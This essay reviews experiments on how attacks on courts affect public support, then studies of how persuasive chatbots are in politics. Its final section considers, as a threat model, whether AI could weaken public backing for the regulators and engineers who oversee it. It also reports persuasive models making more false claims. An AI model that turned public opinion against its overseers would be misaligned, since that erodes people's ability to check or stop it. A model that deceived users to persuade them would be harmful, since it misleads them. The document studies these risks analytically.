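Populist politicians describe politics as a struggle between a good people and a corrupt elite. They can easily portray judges as part of that elite, since judges in most countries are unelected and better educated than most voters. Juzgenbayev tested whether describing judges this way reduces diffuse support for the Czech Constitutional Court in *Framing the Judiciary* (2025).

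The experiment used a real ruling from February 2021, eight months before a general election, in which the Court struck down parts of the electoral law, including the formula for turning votes into seats. The prime minister at the time, Andrej Babiš, was a populist who had publicly attacked the courts but had too few allies in the Senate to take control of them.

Juzgenbayev recruited Czechs in the summer of 2023, mostly through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of the 1,996 who finished the survey, 1,312 passed an attention check. Everyone read a short account of the ruling based on the Court's own explanation. The control group read only this account, and each of the other groups read one version with added details.

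| Message | Added details | Effect on diffuse support |
|---|---|---|
| Populist | The people do not elect the judges, most of whom trained with a small network of scholars at two selective law schools. Elected members of parliament had passed the law. | None detected |
| Partisan | The ruling made it harder for the respondent's preferred party to compete and helped its rivals. | None detected |
| Procedural | The Court waited over three years, then ruled unexpectedly just before the election and gave supporters of the law too little time to respond. | None detected |

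Juzgenbayev had registered his predictions before collecting the data, and all three main ones failed. He had also expected the populist message to work better on people with populist attitudes, men, people without a degree and people who called themselves working class. He found no clear sign of that either, though he concedes the sample may have been too small to detect such differences.

The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect. If about 328 people read each version and the standard deviation was 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the smallest statistically significant difference would be

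1.96 × 0.25 × √(1 − 0.68²) × √(2/328) ≈ 0.03

In a pilot study, people's initial feelings about the Court had a correlation of 0.68 with their later answers, so adjusting for those feelings makes the comparison more precise. In Nelson and Gibson's 2017 experiment, the gap between the law professors' two charges was about 0.07 on the same scale, so the Czech experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size.

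However, the messages had no speaker, and in the American experiments people's reactions depended heavily on whether they liked or believed the critic. The populist message was also dry, mentioning where the judges had studied but not accusing them of corruption or of thwarting the people. The result suggests that reminding people that judges are unelected does little harm, but it is weaker evidence of what Babiš could achieve by denouncing judges himself.

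Juzgenbayev also cites a 2019 study in which Gonzalez-Ocantos and Dinas found that populist framing had a negligible effect on whether people accepted a ruling. In another cited study, Magalhães and colleagues found that people in Norway and Portugal thought a court less fair after learning who had appointed its judges. Opinions about a court's fairness concern how it behaves, and they may change more easily than views about how much power it should have.

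Czechs with populist attitudes supported the Court much less than others, and so did voters for Babiš's party, ANO. Years of attacks could have caused this, but people who already distrusted judges may also have been drawn to a populist party. The sample was younger, better educated and more trusting of institutions than the Czech population. Juzgenbayev points out that trusting people have more room to lose trust, but they may also be the hardest to persuade.

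### Choosing between judicial reforms

Fontana doubted that people who endorse judicial independence in a survey would act on it, because they know which answer they are supposed to give. Engst and Gschwend, in *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, tried to avoid this problem by never asking about independence directly. In 2020 they surveyed 11,352 people in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person saw six pairs of invented plans for reforming their country's highest court and chose the plan they preferred from each pair.

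Each plan had three randomly chosen parts: a reform, a proposer and a response from the court's judges. Three of the reforms would weaken the court. They let the government name half the judges, made judges seek parliament's approval every three years, or let three quarters of parliament override a ruling. The harmless reform gave the court more administrative staff. The proposer was the government, one of three parties or a non-partisan committee of legal experts. The judges said the plan "potentially threatens", "threatens" or "definitely threatens" their independence.

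A participant might have to choose between a harmful reform from a government she likes and a harmless one from a party she dislikes. From thousands of such choices, the researchers estimated how much each part of a plan mattered. The table gives some of their estimates as scores, where a lower score means people were less likely to choose a plan with that feature.

| Part of the plan | All respondents | Government supporters |
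|---|---|---|
| Government names half the judges, instead of more staff | −0.58 | −0.39 |
| Parliament can override rulings, instead of more staff | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Parliament reconfirms judges, instead of more staff | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Proposed by the government, instead of experts | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Proposed by the largest left-wing party, instead of experts | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Judges say "definitely threatens", instead of "potentially" | −0.28 | −0.20 |

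The "government supporters" are the third of respondents who placed themselves closest to their government on an ideological scale, so some of them may not have voted for it. Adding up the scores for each plan gives the approximate chance that someone prefers plan A to plan B:

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose two plans have the same proposer and the same response from the judges, but one lets the government name half the judges and the other adds staff. The formula predicts that 36 percent of all respondents would choose the first plan. Among government supporters, who stand to gain from it, only 40 percent would. Engst and Gschwend conclude that government supporters show a credible commitment to judicial independence.

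That commitment looks weaker when the proposals come from different parties. Suppose the government proposes to name half the judges, and the largest left-wing party, which was in opposition in most of these countries, proposes more staff. For government supporters the scores are −0.48 and −0.70, so about 55 percent of them would choose the government's plan to weaken the court, compared with about 45 percent of all respondents. The calculation assumes that a reform is equally unpopular whoever proposes it, and it averages over countries with very different governments. Still, it suggests that many people who value an independent court would give up some of its independence to avoid siding with a party they dislike.

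The design has two weaknesses. People had to choose one of the plans, so they may have opposed even the one they chose. The judges also objected to every plan, even the one that only gave them more staff. This must have puzzled some respondents and may have made the judges' warnings less convincing.

Parliament's involvement made harmful reforms more acceptable. In France and Hungary, people even preferred having parliament regularly reconfirm judges to adding staff. Some respondents may not have noticed the threat to the court, while others may have thought elected representatives had a right to decide. Either way, a government with a majority has a reason to act through parliament, as PiS did in Poland.

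### Polarisation and distrust of courts

Government supporters resisted giving the government half the appointments in every country except Poland, where they were about as likely to choose that reform as extra staff. Resistance was stronger in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden than in Hungary and Poland. Engst and Gschwend link such differences to polarisation, which they measure by how much people vary in how far they feel from the government ideologically. A one-point increase on this measure was associated with a 15-percentage-point rise in government supporters' preference for the appointments reform over extra staff.

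A plausible reason is that polarisation makes losing power seem worse to voters. A voter who finds the opposition only slightly worse than her own side risks little by protecting a court that may rule for either of them, but one who fears the opposition may want her own government to control the judges.

Existing rules for choosing judges may also explain part of the pattern. In Poland, an absolute majority in the lower house of parliament already elects every judge on the Constitutional Tribunal, so letting the government name half of them would change little. In Germany, a judge needs two thirds of the votes in one of parliament's chambers, so the same reform would remove an important protection for the opposition. The researchers adjusted for whether a country's government already selects some judges, but that adjustment treats Poland and Germany alike.

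Judges' warnings seem to be less effective where people distrust the courts. The judges' strongest warning made government supporters less likely to support a plan in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but had no clear effect in Hungary, Italy, Poland or Spain. For each extra point of average trust in the court, on an 11-point scale, the warning reduced support by about two more percentage points. If low trust causes people to ignore judges, a government that first damages trust will find it easier to weaken the court later. But nine countries are too few to show cause and effect, and people in some of them may distrust their courts because politicians already control those courts.

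### Attacking a court or an agency

While the European experiment measured opinions of reforms, Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts “different?”*, measured the consequences for the politician who proposes them. In the summer of 2019 they surveyed 1,586 Americans about an imaginary senator seeking re-election who had introduced one of three bills. One would stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases about accommodations for LGBT people in public schools, another would stop the Department of Education from regulating the same subject, and the third would rename a post office after Benjamin Franklin.

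Respondents said whether they approved of the senator and the bill, whether they would vote for the senator and whether they would help the campaign. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.52 for the senator who renamed the post office. The average was 0.07 lower for the one who restricted the Department of Education, and another 0.06 lower for the one who restricted the Court. Voters therefore penalised an attack on the Court more than a similar attack on an agency, although the difference was modest.

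The next table shows how this extra penalty varied with the senator's party.

| Senator's party | Extra penalty for attacking the Court | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own party | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Not stated | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| The other party | 0.10 | below 0.01 |

Driscoll and Nelson conclude that the penalty disappears when people share the attacker's party. The estimates are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it, because the gap of 0.07 between the top and bottom rows could be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 0.10, based on a rough calculation from the p-values. When the researchers looked only at whether people would vote for the senator, they found no extra penalty for attacking the Court, even among people from the other party.

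The extra penalty may also have come from the Supreme Court's popularity rather than its being a court. In the same survey, 65 percent of respondents thought the Supreme Court was doing a good job, compared with 45 percent for the Department of Education. Voters might protect a popular agency just as strongly as a court, and a court that became unpopular might lose this extra protection.

### How much an attack costs

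The same researchers measured the size of the penalty in two other experiments. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson asked 2,000 Americans in August 2021 about a senator who supported or opposed a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on controversial subjects such as abortion. When the survey did not give the senator's party, supporting the plan lowered the senator's score by 0.14. Supporting it also lowered the scores of senators from the respondent's own party and from the other party, with no significant difference between the two.

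The experiment with the Department of Education was too imprecise to show that party loyalty reduces the penalty, so its apparent contradiction with this result may not be real. Respondents did favor their own party's senators. A senator who supported the plan scored 0.42 if they were from the respondent's party and 0.19 if they were from the other party.

Respondents also divided $1,000 between the senator, the senator's opponent and a different Senate race. If they did not know the senator's party, they gave $132 less to a senator who supported the plan than to one who opposed it, and $134 more to the senator's opponent. If the senator belonged to their own party, they gave $104 less, but only $29 of that went to the opponent and the rest went to the other race.

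In a November 2019 experiment, 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk chose between pairs of imaginary candidates who differed in party, policies and attitude to the Court. The table shows how much each factor changed a candidate's chance of being chosen when a Democrat faced a Republican.

| Factor | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the respondent's party | about +25 |
| Supports background checks for gun buyers, or protecting LGBT people from discrimination | +13 to +15 |
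| Supports curbing the Court | about −4 |

Almost all of the 4-point penalty came from the third of respondents with the highest diffuse support, who were 15 points less likely to choose a candidate who wanted to curb the Court. The thirds with moderate and low support imposed no clear penalty, so a court needs more than mild public approval of its independence.

Real voters may punish politicians who plan to attack courts even less than participants in the experiments did, because many voters never hear about such plans. But the Americans who support the Court most strongly tend to know more about politics, and people who know more are more likely to vote. These supporters could therefore have a disproportionate influence on an election.

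### How electoral punishment can fail while support holds

These results help estimate how an attack might affect an election. Suppose 70 percent of voters want to leave a court's powers alone, and all of them still do after a president proposes to curb it, so lasting support for the court has not fallen. Suppose also that 54 percent of voters planned to vote for the president before the proposal.

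Suppose also that a third of those 54, or 18 people, support the court strongly. If the proposal costs the president 15 percent of their votes, as the last experiment suggests it might, and nobody else changes their mind, the president is left with

54 − (18 × 0.15) = 51.3 votes

The president still wins, although most voters oppose the proposal. The president would lose the majority only if more than 22 percent of those 18 supporters defected.

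In a closer election, the result can depend on whether defectors vote for the opponent or stay home. A president who started with 52 of 100 votes would fall to about 49.4 and lose if all the defectors voted for the opponent. If they stayed home, only 97.4 votes would remain, and the president would win with 50.7 percent. The donation results suggest that people who turn against their own candidate often prefer to help neither side.

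Something similar may have happened in Poland, where trust in the courts was only three points lower in February 2020 than in January 2016, yet PiS increased its share of the vote in between. In El Salvador, most people objected in principle to dissolving the highest court but supported Bukele when he removed its constitutional judges.

A court's reputation for independence also affects whether voters punish leaders who attack it. Driscoll, Nelson and Krehbiel say in the interview with Grossmann that executives who ignore a court face serious consequences only if the public considers the court independent and values the rule of law. They base this on experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. Judicial capture removes the first condition, which makes it safer for a later government to ignore the court. A leader who persuades voters that the judges already serve the other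 party could have the same effect without replacing any judges.

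## What experiments show about AI systems' power to persuade

People's reactions to reading a politician's attack on a court depended heavily on what they thought of the politician. Few people feel strongly about a chatbot, but it can answer someone's objections one by one and back each answer with facts. Since late 2024, researchers have run experiments to measure how much conversations with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, change political opinions.

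### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

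In a typical version of the experiment, participants' opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The table shows how much various changes increased a conversation's effect.

| Change | Extra effect in points |
|---|---|
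| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (predicted) | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to pick the chatbot's replies. This selection raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot too. Tailoring replies to each person, which many people had feared most, added very little.

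Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment.

When AI systems made more claims, they often made more false ones. The researchers used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims and found 81 percent of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

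The false claims may be a by-product rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but that test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among versions of the experiment with similar numbers of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

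### Chatbots against advertisements and expert humans

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment from December 2024. Some people watched a three-minute video of a person making a case for immigrants, and others discussed the subject with a chatbot running on Claude 3.5. The chatbot was not significantly more persuasive than the video.

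Chen, Kalla and Le, who had all worked on that experiment, found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 people. Some of the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 14.

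Other chatbots argued against a $15 federal minimum wage and also moved opinion by 14 points. A technical fault had left the advertisement on that subject blank, so the researchers estimated the effect of human persuasion at 6 points by adjusting the result of their earlier study for differences between the two samples.

These comparisons give the chatbots an advantage. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote 614 words, about four times as many as a speaker says in a minute. The immigration video in the earlier experiment was also much longer than the one in 2025, so part of the chatbots' apparent progress since then may come from comparing them with a less persuasive video.

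In November 2025 the same researchers tested four models on another 6,157 people, without a human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. The gaps between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance. Claude's lead over Grok on the minimum wage, 17 points to 11, is three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

Their results also complicate the finding about information. Telling GPT-5 to use facts cut its effect from 20 points to 11, while the same instruction made Claude slightly more persuasive. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by contacting a representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. But a model may make such appeals mainly to people it has already partly convinced, so the appeals may not have caused the larger changes.

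In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by having humans and AI systems use the same text chat. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants discussed British policies without being sure whether their partner was a person.

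The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best of them could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for the public | 7.2 |
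| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to depend on how much they can write. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to that speed and length, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. This fits the idea that the systems persuade mainly through the information they give, although shorter messages also leave less room for anything else that might persuade.

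Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Developers have released stronger models since these experiments ended, so the AI systems' lead over humans may have grown.

### Facts and source cues

Information can persuade someone who knows nothing about the speaker, which a source cue cannot do. But people seldom check facts during a conversation, so whether information persuades them also depends on whether they believe the speaker.

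Some labels make little difference to a chatbot's influence. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told some people that GPT-4o was a new American model and others that it was a new Chinese one, but the label did not change how persuasive it was. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that labelling content as AI-generated did little to reduce its effect, but that disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions showed more promise.

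Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own view. People were more receptive when they believed AI had written it, perhaps because they did not see AI as belonging to the other side.

That advantage could disappear if people came to see a chatbot as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After they discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, their agreement with it fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

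Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, a 28 percent smaller drop. They also wrote more and argued back more.

The warning may have been more effective than that figure suggests. The researchers selected people who had just expressed the belief, and some would have expressed it less strongly the second time without any conversation. If this accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the warning reduced the chatbot's real effect by

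0.34 / (1.20 − 0.20) = 34 percent

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that did not mention either party. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct a model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the effect of conversations with GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, a reduction of about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

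These warnings made the chatbots less persuasive but did not cause a backlash like the one Armaly found among a politician's opponents. Distrust of a chatbot seems to make people resist its arguments without pushing them towards the opposite view, at least on economic and social policy.

### Movement in the same direction

A politician's attack can move people in opposite directions that nearly cancel out in the national average, but participants in the chatbot experiments mostly moved toward the chatbot's position. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, which saw no warning about bias, GPT-4.1 persuaded both Democrats and Republicans. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots argued against whatever view each participant held. After adjusting for changes in the control group, they persuaded 17 to 26 percent of a policy's initial opponents to support it and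 8 to 12 percent of its initial supporters to drop their support.

Those participants did not all hear the same argument, however. The *Levers* experiments come closer to what would happen if a campaign used one argument on everyone. The average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the model's position at the start. If half the participants disagreed, the average effect on the other half was

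(9.4 − 0.5 × 15.2) / 0.5 = 3.6 points

On average, people who already agreed with the model or had no firm view still moved towards its position, though less than people who disagreed. The smaller shift is natural because many of them had little room to move. If a chatbot lowered support for an institution by five points in one party and three in another of the same size, average support across the two would fall by four.

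Even in a presidential election, a chatbot can move voters towards the candidate they oppose. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study of more than 2,000 Americans in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier research. The effects were larger in elections in Canada and Poland. The study used 12 models, none more advanced than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

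Rival messages can still cancel each other out. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, notes that chatbots arguing for Trump influenced voters as well. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same people, voters' average views might barely change. None of the main experiments let a second chatbot answer the first, so they show only the effect of hearing one side.

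### Petitions and donations

Changing people's opinions is of limited use to a campaign if nobody acts on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and facial recognition. Signers had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

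In September 2025, a conversation with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than one about a neutral topic. In March 2026, with GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effect was 19.7 points. Newer models may explain some of the increase, but the persuasion strategies and some of the petitions had also changed.

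The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, they compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

With so few data points, a correlation had to exceed about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate link. These figures also compare methods of persuasion, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

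The results for information are better evidence that changing minds differs from prompting action. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model combine strategies. In both experiments, approaches that people said taught them more changed attitudes more but did not increase signing more.

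Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. A chatbot could therefore help a campaign by getting sympathisers to act, even if it converted nobody. A survey of attitudes would miss much of that effect.

Information about what an action will achieve can still encourage people to take it. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 told participants what individual donations do for Save the Children, and the participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The conversation increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

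Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are minor sacrifices, so neither result shows that a chatbot could get someone to change their vote or join a strike.

### How long the effects last

In the *Levers* experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, surveying 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations.

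| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect after 5–10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |

About 14 percent of the AI systems' effect therefore remained. In the *Levers* experiments, about 60 percent of the effect disappeared in the first month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, only about 1 percent would have been left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). The models and issues were different, but the comparison suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

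The effect on donations did not last. When the researchers offered people another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. A campaign would probably have to contact people shortly before it needed them to act, or keep talking to them. Nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations build a larger effect or mostly restore one that has faded.

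### Who would have the conversation

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. In the study of presidential candidates, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside an experiment, a campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot and keep their attention for several minutes.

The 2026 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court shows how hard that can be. A political committee that supported Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, hired the company Convos to text voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the messages offered the help of a virtual assistant and went to voters the committee had identified as undecided. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos messaged over a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations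 with them in under three weeks.

That is about one conversation for every hundred voters. If each one had moved a voter by 12.9 points, as in the experiments with expert humans, the average change among everyone who received a message would have been

0.01 × 12.9 ≈ 0.13 points

Taylor won easily, but no one has published an estimate of how many votes the chatbot changed. The chatbot could have mattered more in a close race, especially if the people who replied really were undecided.

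General-purpose chatbots don't have to get people to reply, because people start the conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots each week, sometimes to talk about politics. A company that builds one could influence far more people than a campaign that sends unwanted texts, even if each conversation had a much smaller effect.

### Courts, judges and regulators

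No published experiment seems to have measured whether AI can change people's support for courts, judges or regulators. The Wisconsin chatbot was about who should sit on a court, not how much power the court should have, and nobody measured its effect.

In the closest experiment on a public institution, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-generated articles and chatbot conversations could protect 5,432 registered American voters against election misinformation in the weeks around the 2024 vote. They wanted to strengthen trust in elections, so their experiment is a poor guide to how much a chatbot could weaken trust in an institution by attacking it.

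The petition experiments also measured support for the organisations behind the petitions, such as the civil liberties group Liberty. In the March 2026 experiment, the conversations raised that support by 0.18 standard deviations, slightly more than they raised support for the petitions themselves (0.15). AI can therefore change how people feel about an organisation as well as a policy. But the chatbots praised campaign groups, which people may see quite differently from a court that can overrule a government.

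Measuring opinions on a minimum wage or college fees is also a poor substitute for measuring diffuse support. People know little about most courts and regulators, which might make them easier to persuade. In the experiments that compared AI systems with expert humans, the AI systems' lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue. But diffuse support often changes less than approval does. A chatbot that listed a court's worst rulings might therefore lower approval within minutes without making most people more willing to let a president ignore the court.

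## Whether AI could weaken public backing for those who oversee it

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can turn people against a regulator, so the case for expecting it has to draw on research on courts and persuasion, and on a few real events. An overseer here means a person or body with authority to check, restrict or stop an AI system. The case also depends on the overseer, because some need public support much more than others.

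### Which overseers need public support

| Overseer | Typical decision | Whose help it needs | How public opinion matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Orders a company to delay a model | The company, the courts and the legislature | Voters elect the legislators who set its powers and budget |
| Government testing institute | Reports that a model is dangerous | Ministers and developers, who decide what to do about it | Ministers may want to be seen to act |
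| Company safety board | Blocks a release | The company's executives | Customers and investors can put pressure on executives |
| Engineer with shutdown access | Switches a system off | Nobody at first, though managers can switch it back on | Hardly at all when the engineer acts |

A regulator is the closest equivalent to a court, because it issues orders that others must obey and elected politicians can take away its powers. Much AI oversight in the United States is still new or only proposed. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that the White House unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, also backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". If requiring such a switch took an act of Congress, it would depend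 partly on voters, because they elect the members who would have to pass it.

An engineer who can switch an AI system off doesn't need public support to do it, but she does need to keep her job. OpenAI dismissed three employees that same month, and one of them said it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is only one side's account, but internal overseers have to worry about being dismissed for such reasons. Since an overseer's managers could stop her directly, a campaign to change public opinion would be a roundabout way to do it.

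### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI could weaken oversight by changing public opinion has four premises:

1. Overseers need other people to carry out their decisions.
2. Those people pay attention to public opinion.
3. Messages can lower the public's opinion of an overseer.
4. AI can deliver such messages with a larger net effect than politicians have had.

A regulator clearly needs others' help, but the engineer has little need for it, so the argument applies mainly to public bodies. The other premises are harder to judge. The research on courts only partly supports the idea that hostile messages lower people's opinion of their target. Attacks reduced approval of a court's work more readily than support for its powers, and their effect depended heavily on whether people believed or liked the critic.

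### Whether politicians follow voters on AI

Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed limits on AI in the November midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. But Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman who had already co-written an AI bill, so she had reason to read the election that way.

How politicians behave under pressure is better evidence. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican state legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He made the AI industry's political money a campaign issue and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored an AI law in New York, lost a congressional race in which both sides of the AI debate spent money. One observer told Axios that the main industry group's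 silence about his defeat suggested the group knew it had not caused the loss. Fortune (2026) concluded that by late June AI companies were getting "very little in return" for their spending across 35 elections.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending by AI-focused political committees at $72.3 million by early November. Committees that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, while pro-safety committees and critics of the industry spent $44.4 million. AI companies and their leaders paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the industry network Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that favours safety rules.

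The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's groups had failed and pro-safety groups had "won big". He expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

But the Democrats won by a landslide, and party explains many of the results at least as well as AI does. Leading the Future backed Republicans in all three competitive races it entered and lost each one. The Democrats backed by the pro-safety network won, while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the industry network's Democrat beat the pro-safety network's Republican. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The election therefore shows that the industry's spending could not overcome a strong national swing, but it is weaker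 evidence of what the same money could do in an ordinary year.

Analysts also disagree about how much voters cared about AI. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, whereas The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But the question combined AI with data centres, a local issue on many ballots, and voters can call any number of issues major.

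The figure is lower when people have to choose among issues. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21 percent of Americans put AI among their top five issues in October, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. A politician who ignored the public on AI might therefore lose few votes, just as candidates in the American experiments lost few for proposing to curb a court. But the share who named AI had tripled since December 2025, so the political risk of ignoring the public is growing.

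### What Americans thought about AI regulation in 2026

Anyone trying to turn Americans against AI regulation would have to overcome broad support for it. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

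Polls on other questions had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in September and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

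The parties are also closer on AI regulation than on the Supreme Court. Navigator Research found that 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation. Overall support had risen from 60 to 66 percent since December 2025, despite the industry's campaign spending.

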